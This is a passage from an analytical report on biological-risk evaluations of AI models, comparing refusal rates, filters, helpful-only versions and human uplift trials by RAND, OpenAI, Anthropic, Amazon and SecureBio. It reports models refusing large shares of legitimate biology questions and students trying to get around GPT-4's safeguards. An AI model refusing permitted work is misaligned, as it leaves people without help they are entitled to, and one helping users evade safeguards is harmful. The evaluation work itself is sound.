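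A filter cannot bring the total intervention rate below the provider's own refusal rate. Mahato tested four models on 181 biology questions that the question set's creator had labelled legitimate. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. Mahato had set a 20% limit on interventions against legitimate questions. No filter setting could meet it with either Claude model, because the provider's refusals alone exceeded 20%.

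The separation also changes how much of the blocking is attributed to the model and how much to the filters. In a second experiment, Mahato used 47 matched sets of prompts on the same topics, some harmless and some "dual-use" (useful for both research and harm). Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the 47 harmless ones, a difference of 55.3 percentage points. With either of two filters added, the whole system still appeared to distinguish the prompts well, but one filter contributed nothing to the difference and the other reduced it by 4.3 points. No dual-use prompt reached the filters, so the experiment can't show how they would have handled one.

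In Mahato's results, using a Claude model to filter Gemini 3.5 Flash also had a small effect on benchmark scores. The WMDP-Bio score fell by 5 points, and the LAB-Bench score did not change. A reader who saw only the LAB-Bench result would conclude that the filter had no effect on the model's performance in biology.

The study has considerable limits, most of which Mahato states. It didn't measure human outcomes, so it can't show whether a refusal would have stopped anyone from doing anything. The labels for which questions are "legitimate" come from the published question sets, not from an agreed standard. Mahato chose the analysis of the first four models after looking at the data, and could not complete a planned test of another company's model because it was unavailable. The automated judges meant to check what remained in edited answers performed too poorly to use, so the study can't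 establish that edited answers were any less informative.

*P* is also coarse for this comparison because it covers everything that happens on the provider's side, without distinguishing a model's own refusal from a block by the provider's classifier. SecureBio records those two separately. An evaluator who wants to know what a trial would gain from a classifier exemption needs both SecureBio's distinction and Mahato's.

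### Carrying a score over to the production model

Suppose a developer publishes a helpful-only score of 60% on VCT, and a reader wants to estimate the public version's score. A refusal rate such as Mahato's 33.1%, even if it were right, would only place that score between 27% and 60%.

The rate would probably be wrong as well. Mahato's results for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, show how much it depends on the questions:

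| Questions | Refused by the provider |
|---|---|
| LAB-Bench (ordinary research tasks) | 0 of 107 |
| BioCalibrate, harmless version | 31 of 104 (30%) |
| RefusalBench, harmless version | 21 of 47 (45%) |
| BioCalibrate, adversarial version | 92 of 104 (88%) |
| RefusalBench, dual-use version | 47 of 47 (100%) |

The first three rows all contain questions that the model should answer, yet the refusal rate ranges from zero to 45%. This is partly because test sets for excessive refusal consist of harmless questions that sound dangerous, whereas LAB-Bench tests routine skills. Each rate depends on the mix of subjects and phrasing in its question set, and that mix is different in VCT and in the questions that a novice asks in a laboratory.

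Refusal rates that cover all subjects are also a poor guide to refusals in biology. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests on its standard evaluations, which span topics from child safety to elections. Biology users may see more refusals, because Anthropic released the model with the same expanded biology safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

A reader who has both an original and an adjusted score on the same benchmark can estimate the score without refusals more precisely. For Astra on VCT, OpenAI's two figures put it between 55.8% and 63.1%, a range of 7 points instead of 33. Running a helpful-only version and the production model on identical questions would be better still, provided the evaluator also compares their scores on the questions that neither refused. If those scores differ by more than chance, as they may have on OpenAI's protein task, refusals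 are not the only cause of the gap between the two versions.

Any such measurement should also be dated, because safeguards change. Mahato began collecting answers on 23 July 2026, about two weeks before Constantin reported that Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards had been loosened. Fable 5 was not among the models in the study, but Mahato wants the result repeated under different versions of the provider's policy before anyone treats it as stable.

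## The 2024 attack-planning studies by RAND and OpenAI

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study of whether language models help people plan a biological attack on paper. Both tested models from 2023, so their results don't show what current models can do. The studies are still useful for comparing configurations, because RAND left its models' safeguards on while OpenAI gave some participants a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. RAND concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models' capabilities, while OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". One proposed explanation for the difference is that safeguards limited the help RAND's participants received.

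### RAND's red-team exercise

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 45 researchers play attackers in 15 three-person cells. Twelve were "red cells", each of which RAND tried to staff with a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew language models. Three red cells worked on each of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a model labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and a model labelled LLM B. RAND did not name the models, to avoid giving a misleading impression of any one product's risk.

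The cells had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write an attack plan. They used the models through a custom chat interface and received guidance on writing their own system prompts. This setup differed somewhat from what the public used, but RAND tested both models only with their safeguards in place.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the feasibility of each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, discussed them at a two-day meeting and then gave final scores. A plan's viability, *V*, was the geometric mean of its biological score *B* and its operational score *O*:

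*V* = √(*B* × *O*)

This formula penalises plans with uneven scores. A plan that scores 3 on both counts has a viability of 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
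| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight red cells with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the four without one. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. But the exercise was so small that it could detect only a difference of about 1 point, and RAND estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many cells. The scores in the table give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having a model. A large benefit on this scale is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

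The chat logs and interviews show that LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, and that its users went back to searching the internet. One cell found it "hard to even use as a research assistant". LLM B answered more readily, and one cell called it "very forthcoming", but its users had to spend time checking its answers. In the first scenario, the cell with LLM B said it had got the information it needed, but then produced the lowest-scoring plan of any red cell.

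RAND also ran three extra cells on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 with LLM A and 1.25 with LLM B. RAND added the third, a "black cell" of people highly experienced with language models, after noticing that the red cells were struggling to get useful help. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 cells.

RAND attributed that score to the black cell's diligent reading of the academic literature, not to anything it got from the model, so the score may not show that refusals had held the other cells back. The judges also never formally discussed the black cell's plan. Discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, and a similar reduction would have put the black cell's plan below the best red cell's. RAND concluded that the make-up of a cell probably mattered more than whether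 it had a model.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students individually. All of them could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. The experts had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone answered five written research questions, one for each stage from choosing a threat to releasing it. Each question concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and the median participant took about three.

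Graders scored answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which participants had access to GPT-4. The accuracy score measured whether an answer included the key steps, and the completeness score measured whether it included the practical details those steps required. Participants who missed a preliminary step got no credit for more advanced steps in the same part of the answer. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points out that a participant who made one early mistake could score about the same as one who got nothing right.

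Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI tested every measure on every task in each cohort, so it used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold for significance by the number of tests. With ten tests, for example, a p-value would have to be below 0.005 instead of 0.05. None of the gains met the corrected threshold. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

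Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues that the correction was a mistake because it is meant for searches through many unplanned comparisons, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. His objection has merit, and the footnote supports it. But OpenAI measured five outcomes, and singling out the one that is statistically significant without the correction, after seeing the results, would overstate the evidence.

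Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On one of the five tasks, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. The uplift ratio is 4, but only five people reached that score, and chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to GPT-4 about 17% of the time. Marcus also notes that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached this level with GPT-4 than without it, and compares this to five coins all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results are not independent like coin tosses, because the same experts did every task, and a few unusually able people in the GPT-4 group could have raised its results on all of them.

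OpenAI warns against relying on significance tests alone. These tests are designed to prevent false alarms, but in a study of dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect could do much more harm than a false alarm. The results most likely mean that GPT-4 helped a little, but the study was too small to establish how much.

### Which participants had which GPT-4

Of the participants with model access, only the 25 experts used the research version, which was in effect a helpful-only model. The 25 students used the standard GPT-4, equivalent to the gpt-4-0613 snapshot that OpenAI offered to developers.

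Later summaries have tended to lose this detail. In Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a table of studies lists the model simply as GPT-4. A similar table by Gupta and colleagues includes the research version but does not show which cohort had it. A reader of either table could take the experts' and students' results as a clean comparison between two levels of skill. OpenAI tested only two of the four combinations that such a comparison would need:

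| | Standard GPT-4 | Research version |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Not tested | Accuracy +0.88, completeness +0.82 |
| Students | Accuracy +0.25, completeness +0.41 | Not tested |

The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points, 0.63 more than the students', but the experts used the research version of the model and the students used the standard version. Either expertise or the model version could explain the whole difference, or both could have contributed. One could also have increased the gain by more than 0.63 points while the other reduced it. Marcus concludes that experts are the group to worry about, but the research version may have produced some or all of their advantage.

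The students met more refusals than the experts. OpenAI searched the conversations for refusal phrases and found them in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. When it used GPT-4 to classify the responses instead, the gap was much smaller, with 28 problem responses in the student group and 17 in the expert group. Both methods picked up some technical errors, such as lost connections. OpenAI observed that students spent an appreciable amount of time trying to get around the safeguards, which left them less time for the tasks.

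The research version also wrote longer lists (18 items instead of 10 in one example), gave more figures, and was more likely to cite sources, some of which it had invented. Longer lists could directly raise the completeness score, which depends on how many necessary details an answer contains. OpenAI suggests that some of the gain in completeness may reflect people writing down more rather than finding out more. Part of the experts' advantage could therefore come from the research version's writing style and not from differences in refusals.

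About half of the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI argues that the research version helped to make up for this difference, because the experts did not need to know how to get past refusals. Giving it to them makes sense if the aim is to find out the most that GPT-4 could do for an expert. But it also makes the comparison with the students harder to interpret, and OpenAI declines to draw strong conclusions from that comparison. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

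### Whether safeguards explain the difference

Safeguards don't clearly separate the two studies, because half of OpenAI's participants with model access had the standard version, with its safeguards on.

The two studies' results also differ less than their conclusions suggest. Neither study found a statistically significant effect in its own main analysis. In OpenAI's study, the students' gain of 0.25 in accuracy is well within RAND's confidence interval of −1.2 to +0.8, and the experts' gain of 0.88 is just outside it. This comparison is rough because the scales measure different things, but RAND's exercise could easily have missed a benefit of the size that OpenAI found.

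Some of the evidence fits the proposal. RAND's participants complained about refusals, and in OpenAI's study the students, whose model had safeguards, gained less than the other cohort. The students' smaller gain is weak support, however, because they also had less expertise.

RAND's own results point the other way. If refusals were the main obstacle, the cells with LLM B, which answered more readily, should have done better than those with LLM A. Instead they scored 0.56 points below the internet-only cells on average, while the cells with LLM A scored 0.12 points above them. The breakdown into biological and operational scores is more informative, because LLM A's refusals fell mainly on biology:

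| Compared with internet-only cells | LLM A (refused more) | LLM B (refused less) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Operational feasibility | +0.88 | −0.25 |

LLM A's column fits what one would expect from a model that refuses to discuss biology but helps with the rest of a plan. But the cells using LLM B did even worse on biology, although LLM B was more willing to discuss it. None of these differences is statistically significant, and with only four cells per model they could all be due to chance. LLM B may also have been less accurate, which would hide any benefit from its greater willingness to answer. The comparison gives no support to the idea that fewer refusals would have produced better plans, but it also doesn't show that refusals were harmless.

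Safeguards were also only one of many differences between the studies:

| | RAND | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two unnamed models available in summer 2023 | GPT-4 in two versions |
| Safeguards | On for everyone | On for students; research version without refusals for experts |
| Task | One open-ended attack plan | Five separate research questions |
| Participants | Teams of three with mixed skills | Individuals, in an expert and a student cohort |
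| Time | Up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks | One session of up to five hours |
| Scoring | Expert judgment of how feasible the whole plan was | Credit for required steps and details |
| Sample for the main comparison | 8 teams with a model, 4 without | 25 people with GPT-4 and 25 without in each cohort |

Several of these differences could make a model look more useful in OpenAI's study than in RAND's, even if the safeguards had been identical. One of RAND's cells said that LLM A "just saves time". Over seven weeks, a team with only the internet can find most of what a model would have provided sooner, so the time a model saves may not improve the final plan. In a session of a few hours, saving time could lead to better answers. OpenAI found no evidence that people with GPT-4 finished faster, but they could have used the time they saved to write fuller answers.

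The scoring may have had a similar effect. OpenAI's scoring rewarded each correct detail, subject to its rule about early mistakes, so a model that supplied many correct details could raise the score. RAND's judges assessed whether the plan as a whole could work, and one serious flaw could sink a plan that was otherwise correct. RAND's teams also had mixed skills, so a member who knew biology might already have provided what a model would add for someone working alone.

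Peppin and colleagues point out that both studies involved the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks, supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants, and helped design RAND's exercise. The two studies are therefore not fully independent, though this shared involvement can't explain why their results differed.

RAND's logs and interviews are good evidence that refusals deprived the cells with LLM A of some help. They don't show how many points that help would have added, and neither study can show how much of the difference between the two studies comes from safeguards. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people from the same cohort to versions with and without refusals, and give them all the same tasks. Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3 included both kinds of version. OpenAI could have divided its students this way, but for security reasons it allowed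 only vetted experts to use the research version. Outside researchers may not have the option, since, as Walsh notes, independent funding does not in itself give them access to modified models.

The two studies are also of little use for measuring the transfer gap, because neither reports how well a model did alone on the same tasks. RAND didn't name the models it used, so nobody can look up their benchmark scores. GPT-4 has public scores, but they don't necessarily apply to the research version that the experts used.

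The findings are also dated. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues cited both studies to support their view that language models posed no immediate biological risk. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Refusals may also matter less than they did in 2023, since Zhang and colleagues found that the safeguards on newer models did not meaningfully impede novices.

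## Pre-release trials by Anthropic and Amazon

A developer can run human trials of a model before release and choose which version participants use. Anthropic has run several such trials since 2024, and Amazon published a much larger one in July 2026. Several of Anthropic's trials used models without the usual safeguards, so refusals should have affected them far less than they affected RAND's cells. Anthropic also publishes a model's trial results and benchmark scores together in its system card, so readers can check whether both tests used the same version.

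### The 2024 trial of Claude 3

In 2024, Anthropic ran a controlled trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts in three groups. In a table of earlier studies, Gupta and colleagues record that the trial used both the normally trained model and a helpful-only version, which leaves one group as the control. They report that it found no significant uplift. The tasks covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, so the result is not specific to biology.

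Comparing the two versions within one trial could in principle measure the effect of refusals directly, which OpenAI's GPT-4 study could not do. But Anthropic's trial was far too small to show whether the safeguards made a considerable difference or none. With ten people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, enough to put the average person in one group ahead of about 90% of the other. If removing refusals had raised scores by half a standard deviation, the trial would have missed the effect about four times in five.

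The table describes a controlled trial, but the text of the same paper describes both Anthropic's Claude 3 assessment and OpenAI's study as qualitative work without control groups. The text is wrong about OpenAI's study, so the table is probably more reliable. The table also lists a 2025 laboratory trial in which Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but the trial tested only eight people, too few for a null result to mean much. The table does not specify which version of Claude Anthropic used.

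### Planning trials with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Anthropic runs human trials because it considers quiz scores insufficient for judging biological risk. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 outside participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a research tool and a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. This version had extended thinking, which lets the model reason for longer before it answers. They could use any other software but received no advice on how to use it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

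The control group averaged 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculates uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, which are errors serious enough to make the plan fail.

Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of 5, or a raw gain of 0.8, would mean significant additional risk, while a ratio of 2.8 or less would be acceptable. Because the control group averaged 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4 and a gain of 0.75, so no model could have reached either upper threshold. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. That caution was reasonable for such a small trial. The card gives a spread of 13 points around both the control and Opus 4 averages. If these are standard deviations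 and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4 ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.8.

The Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic thinks was probably less capable than the released model. The 21-point gap between the groups therefore reflects both the difference between the two models and the age of the snapshot.

The card's benchmark results come from a mixture of versions:

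| Test | Version tested | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human planning trial | Safeguards removed; earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 | 63% | 42% |
| Long virology task 1 | Helpful-only and final versions; the final ones scored higher | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Best result across snapshots; helpful-only Sonnet 4 for a part that the main model refused | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Questions on biological weapons, answered better than experts | Not stated | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
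| Creative biology questions | Not stated | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The final versions, which had refusal training, did better than the helpful-only versions on the first long virology task. Removing the refusals may therefore not have given the trial participants the most capable Claude.

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tied on the weapons questions, although people did much better with Opus 4. One explanation is that Opus 4 was better at helping people with a long task, which short questions would not measure. Another is that the Sonnet 4 group did worse because it used an older snapshot of the model. Anthropic also considers these scores unreliable because human experts graded the answers.

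The benchmarks also allowed more attempts than the trials. On both long virology tasks, the reported scores are the best of five attempts, whereas each participant submitted one plan. On the creative biology questions, taking the best of 30 answers instead of the average raised Opus 4's score from 0.45 to 0.81. Anthropic prefers the average there because an attacker could not tell which answers were right, an objection that also applies to the best-of-five scores.

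### Virology protocol trials from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's next trials used more qualified participants and a more specialised task. Biologists with doctorate-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence wrote a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a known virus. In the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, the group with the model scored 1.97 times as high as the group with only internet access.

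The trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, had an internet-only group of six people, a group with Opus 4.6 and a group with Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task five times without a human user. Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The card includes the Opus 4.5 trial for comparison:

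| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only group, but none of them produced a complete protocol. Anthropic would have regarded an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable.

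The Mythos Preview group and the runs without people both used a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot. The human participants had search and research tools, while the model alone had a wider set of tools. The card does not label the Opus versions as helpful-only. If the people with Opus 4.6 had a version that could refuse, some of the improvement from 6.6 to 4.3 critical failures would be due to this difference in configuration. Everyone had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the other two model groups over three. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences between trials may have affected the results, and they could help explain why people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5.

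Readers have taken different figures from the chart of average rubric scores. One reading gives 0.64 for people with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for the internet-only group, a ratio of 1.73. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, gives a control score of 0.27, which would make the ratio 2.37. The Opus 4.5 trial had its own control group of 11 people, so the two figures may belong to different control groups. If 0.37 is the right control score for Mythos Preview, its uplift ratio is lower than Opus 4.5's 1.97, although people made fewer critical errors with Mythos Preview. The ratio can fall in this way when the later control group does better, so it is a poor way to rank the two models.

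The runs without people come close to the third condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, in which the model does the trial's own task alone. These runs scored 0.68 on average (*Section 2*). Vaccaro and colleagues' second ratio is therefore about 0.94 (0.64 for people with the model, divided by 0.68 for the model alone). With only 12 people and five runs, a difference this small could easily be chance, and the model had more tools when it worked alone. But people seem to have used most of what the model could do.

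In the same card, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 0.574 on VCT, well above the expert average. But the model's own protocols had between three and five critical failures each, so most of the difference between the benchmark scores and the participants' failed protocols seems to come from the tasks and how graders marked them, and little from the participants.

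Those scores came from slightly different versions of the model than the one used in the trial. Anthropic ran the benchmarks on several snapshots, including a helpful-only one, and reported the highest score on each benchmark. This is a reasonable way to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability, but it tends to select lucky runs. If three snapshots were equally good and each score had a random error of 2 points, the highest would on average be 1.7 points too high. Anthropic used the benchmark results to check that the trial's snapshot was comparable to the released model, so the mismatch is probably small.

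Anthropic has also run trials of more open-ended work. Its evaluation of Opus 4.6 included a creative biology uplift trial. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave ten biologists up to 16 hours to develop a plan for a catastrophic biological event. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they considered the results consistent with those from earlier models. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, a fault that a question bank cannot reveal if all its questions rest on sound premises.

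### Mythos 5 and its successors

For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version in both its biology uplift trial and its benchmarks on known biological weapons, so the trial and benchmarks were better matched in this respect than in the earlier cards. This version scored 0.56 on VCT and 0.77 and 0.91 on the long virology tasks. Anthropic did not directly compare it with the final Mythos 5, but expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities.

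However, the human evidence in this comparison is weak. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a heavy user of language models, planned a catastrophic biological event. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. The card describes no biology teams without the model, so it has no uplift ratio to compare with the benchmark scores. A parallel chemistry trial compared seven chemists using the model with three controls using only the internet, and Anthropic reports significant uplift.

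Mythos 5 also scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on the first long virology task (0.77 against 0.81). Anthropic attributes this to shorter answers, which often left out small steps that the rubric rewarded, and does not regard it as a real loss of ability. A trial participant could ask for the missing steps, so the benchmark, which uses fixed prompts, may understate what participants could get from the same version.

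Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 for a second human exercise because the subject was beneficial and refusals were not a problem. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the teams with general microbiologists beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, and Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

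Six teams are too few to support that interpretation. If all six were equally able, general teams would take the top two places on a given measure one time in five by chance. All six teams had Mythos 5, so the exercise can't show how much the model improved their work. Graders estimated afterwards that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools, but there was no control group to check this estimate.

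Refusals lowered results in Anthropic's uplift trials of Mythos 5.1, but the size of the effect on people remains unknown.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares models on general benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects. Unless otherwise noted, its scores for Claude Fable 5.2, the version with strong safeguards, were obtained with those safeguards on. Anthropic's biology risk tests, however, have often used helpful-only models. If a Fable score from the general benchmarks were compared with a trial of a helpful-only model, the trial participants would have had the less restricted system, which is the reverse of the usual mismatch.

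### Amazon's study of a pre-release model

Amazon's study was much larger. It produced usable plans from 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The biology participants had taken at least one college course in the life sciences but had not completed a degree in the field. Gupta and colleagues divided them into three groups:

| Group | Biology participants | First day, six hours | Second day, four hours |
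|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 45 | Search engine only | Revised their plan with the model |
| Control only | 45 | Search engine only | Did not return |
| Treatment only | 49 | Model available | Did not return |

The study measures two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift is the effect of having the model while writing a plan from scratch. The study estimates it by comparing the 49 treatment-only participants with the 90 who had no model on the first day. "Revisionist" uplift is the improvement in the crossover group's plans between the two days. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

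In the revisionist comparison, the crossover group had four more hours as well as the model, and no group spent a second day revising without the model. Some improvement could therefore come from the extra time, which would tend to exaggerate the model's benefit. This flaw makes a positive result harder to trust and a null result somewhat more convincing.

Gupta and colleagues found no "material uplift" in biology, which they describe as the domain with the least uplift of the four. Their strict standard required that, on at least one measure, both kinds of uplift be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and be at least 10% of the measure's range. If a real effect had an independent 80% chance of passing each comparison, it would pass both only 64% of the time. The finding therefore does not rule out that the model gave some help.

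The model could still produce good explanations. Experts rated 19% of the sampled biology material as equivalent to expert instruction or better, above the study's 10% threshold. But technical experts gave the model-assisted biology plans an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon as intended. Operational experts, who assessed the non-scientific parts, put the chance at 25%, which shows that a plan's score depends heavily on who grades it.

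Gupta and colleagues say the participants used a pre-release frontier model, which they gave an alias to hide its identity. They do not state whether it had refusal training or active filters. After the study, Amazon trained the model against the problems it had found and updated its content moderation. The participants therefore used a version without at least those measures, and the findings do not describe the deployed model.

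Amazon then repeated the tests and found that the modified model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The main concern had been radiological plans, the only kind with material uplift. The retest suggests that safeguards can change a trial's result, but the training and the moderation changed together, so it can't separate their effects. It also provides little evidence about biology, where the original model had not reached the threshold for material uplift.

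Gupta and colleagues argue that general benchmarks alone can't predict how a model's effects will differ between domains. That may be right, but their study doesn't test it, because they report no benchmark scores for the model. Outsiders can't look up the scores either, because the study refers to the model by an alias. The configuration effect and the transfer gap are therefore both unknown, even though this is one of the largest human studies in the field.

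### What developers can match, and what still differs

Developers have the weights of every snapshot and can make helpful-only versions, switch off classifiers, and run a benchmark and a trial on the same system. Outside researchers usually have to use what the developer offers. For example, participants in Anthropic's trial used Opus 4 with safeguards removed, while SecureBio frequently got refusals from the model.

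An outside trial of some newer products might not test the same model throughout. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, chat app requests that triggered its classifiers went to the latest Opus model, then Opus 4.8, and Anthropic notified the user of the switch. Developers who sent the same requests through the programming interface got a refusal by default. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on VCT, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5, so participants using the app could have received answers from a weaker model on the most sensitive questions. Organisers would need to record each switch to know which models their participants had used.

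Outsiders can get better access before a model's release, but this depends on the developer's cooperation and schedule. Anthropic lets some external evaluators test versions of its models with and without harmlessness training, and it reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.5 before release.

Even developers have not fully matched their own tests:

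| Model | Version used by people | Version behind the virology benchmark scores | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Safeguards removed | A mixture of helpful-only and final versions | Partly |
| Sonnet 4 | Earlier, probably weaker snapshot, safeguards removed | A mixture of versions and snapshots | Poorly |
| Mythos Preview | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Highest score across snapshots and versions | Closely, but not exactly |
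| Mythos 5, catastrophic scenario trial | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Earlier helpful-only version | Well |

Early snapshots are hard to avoid in human trials because trials take longer than benchmark runs. If Anthropic waited for the final version before recruiting people and grading their work, it would have to delay the release or publish the trial afterwards. It could make the trial and benchmark results easier to compare by also running every benchmark on the trial's snapshot and publishing those scores separately.

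Tools are harder to equalise. For the Claude 4 benchmarks, Anthropic studied the model's failures and repeatedly improved its prompts, while the trial participants got no hints about tools. Giving everyone the same tools would not remove that difference in skill. A survey of 18 Anthropic technical staff suggests that the software around a model can matter a great deal. Most said they would rather lose access to Opus 4.5 than to Claude Code, the company's scaffold for programming, and Anthropic concluded that the scaffold contributed more to their productivity than the model did. The survey concerned programming rather than biology, but trial participants who use a strong model through an unfamiliar interface could also get less out of it.

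Time limits also differ, and more time can help models as well as people. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences and designed new ones. Anthropic then gave it eight earlier attempts to learn from and raised its limit for using tools from two hours to 24. Its results improved on every measure except predictions across the full set of sequences. In the human trials, limits ranged from six hours for a first plan in Amazon's study to two days in the Claude 4 trial. Gupta and colleagues told their graders not to mark down brief plans for missing detail that the participants could probably have supplied, because a real attacker might have weeks or months to prepare.

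## The Scale AI and SecureBio study: one set of questions for models and novices

A February 2026 study by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI comes much closer to a matched comparison than the RAND, OpenAI and Amazon trials. Zhang and colleagues compared novices who used models, novices who did not, and models alone on eight shared benchmarks, and had expert scores for four of them.

The people and the automated runs also seem to have used the same kind of model. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any of the models as helpful-only, and two of the models they tested without human users refused most or all of one task. Both groups therefore presumably used models with refusal training, which removes the mismatch between helpful-only and refusal-trained models that causes the most trouble in other comparisons.

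### Participants, tasks and models

Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the coding tasks, and most of them did only one task.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | Time limit per task | Cohort |
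|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 60 | 1.5 hours | 10 people |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours | 10 people |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours | 10 people |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 1.5 hours | 10 people |
| World Class Biology | 20 | 6 hours | 10 people |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 4 hours | 10 people |
| ABC-Bench | 3 | 5 hours | 47 people |
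| Long-Form Virology | 1, in six parts | 13 hours | 47 people |

Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best guess and rated their confidence in it. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

Those with model access used a single tool that connected them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages. Participants could also send one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report.

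The participants were novices in biology, but some had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts, so they may have got more help from the models than most beginners would. Zhang and colleagues also relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds, and one participant in the control condition mentioned past laboratory work.

### What the odds ratio of 4.16 means

The main result is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracies. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

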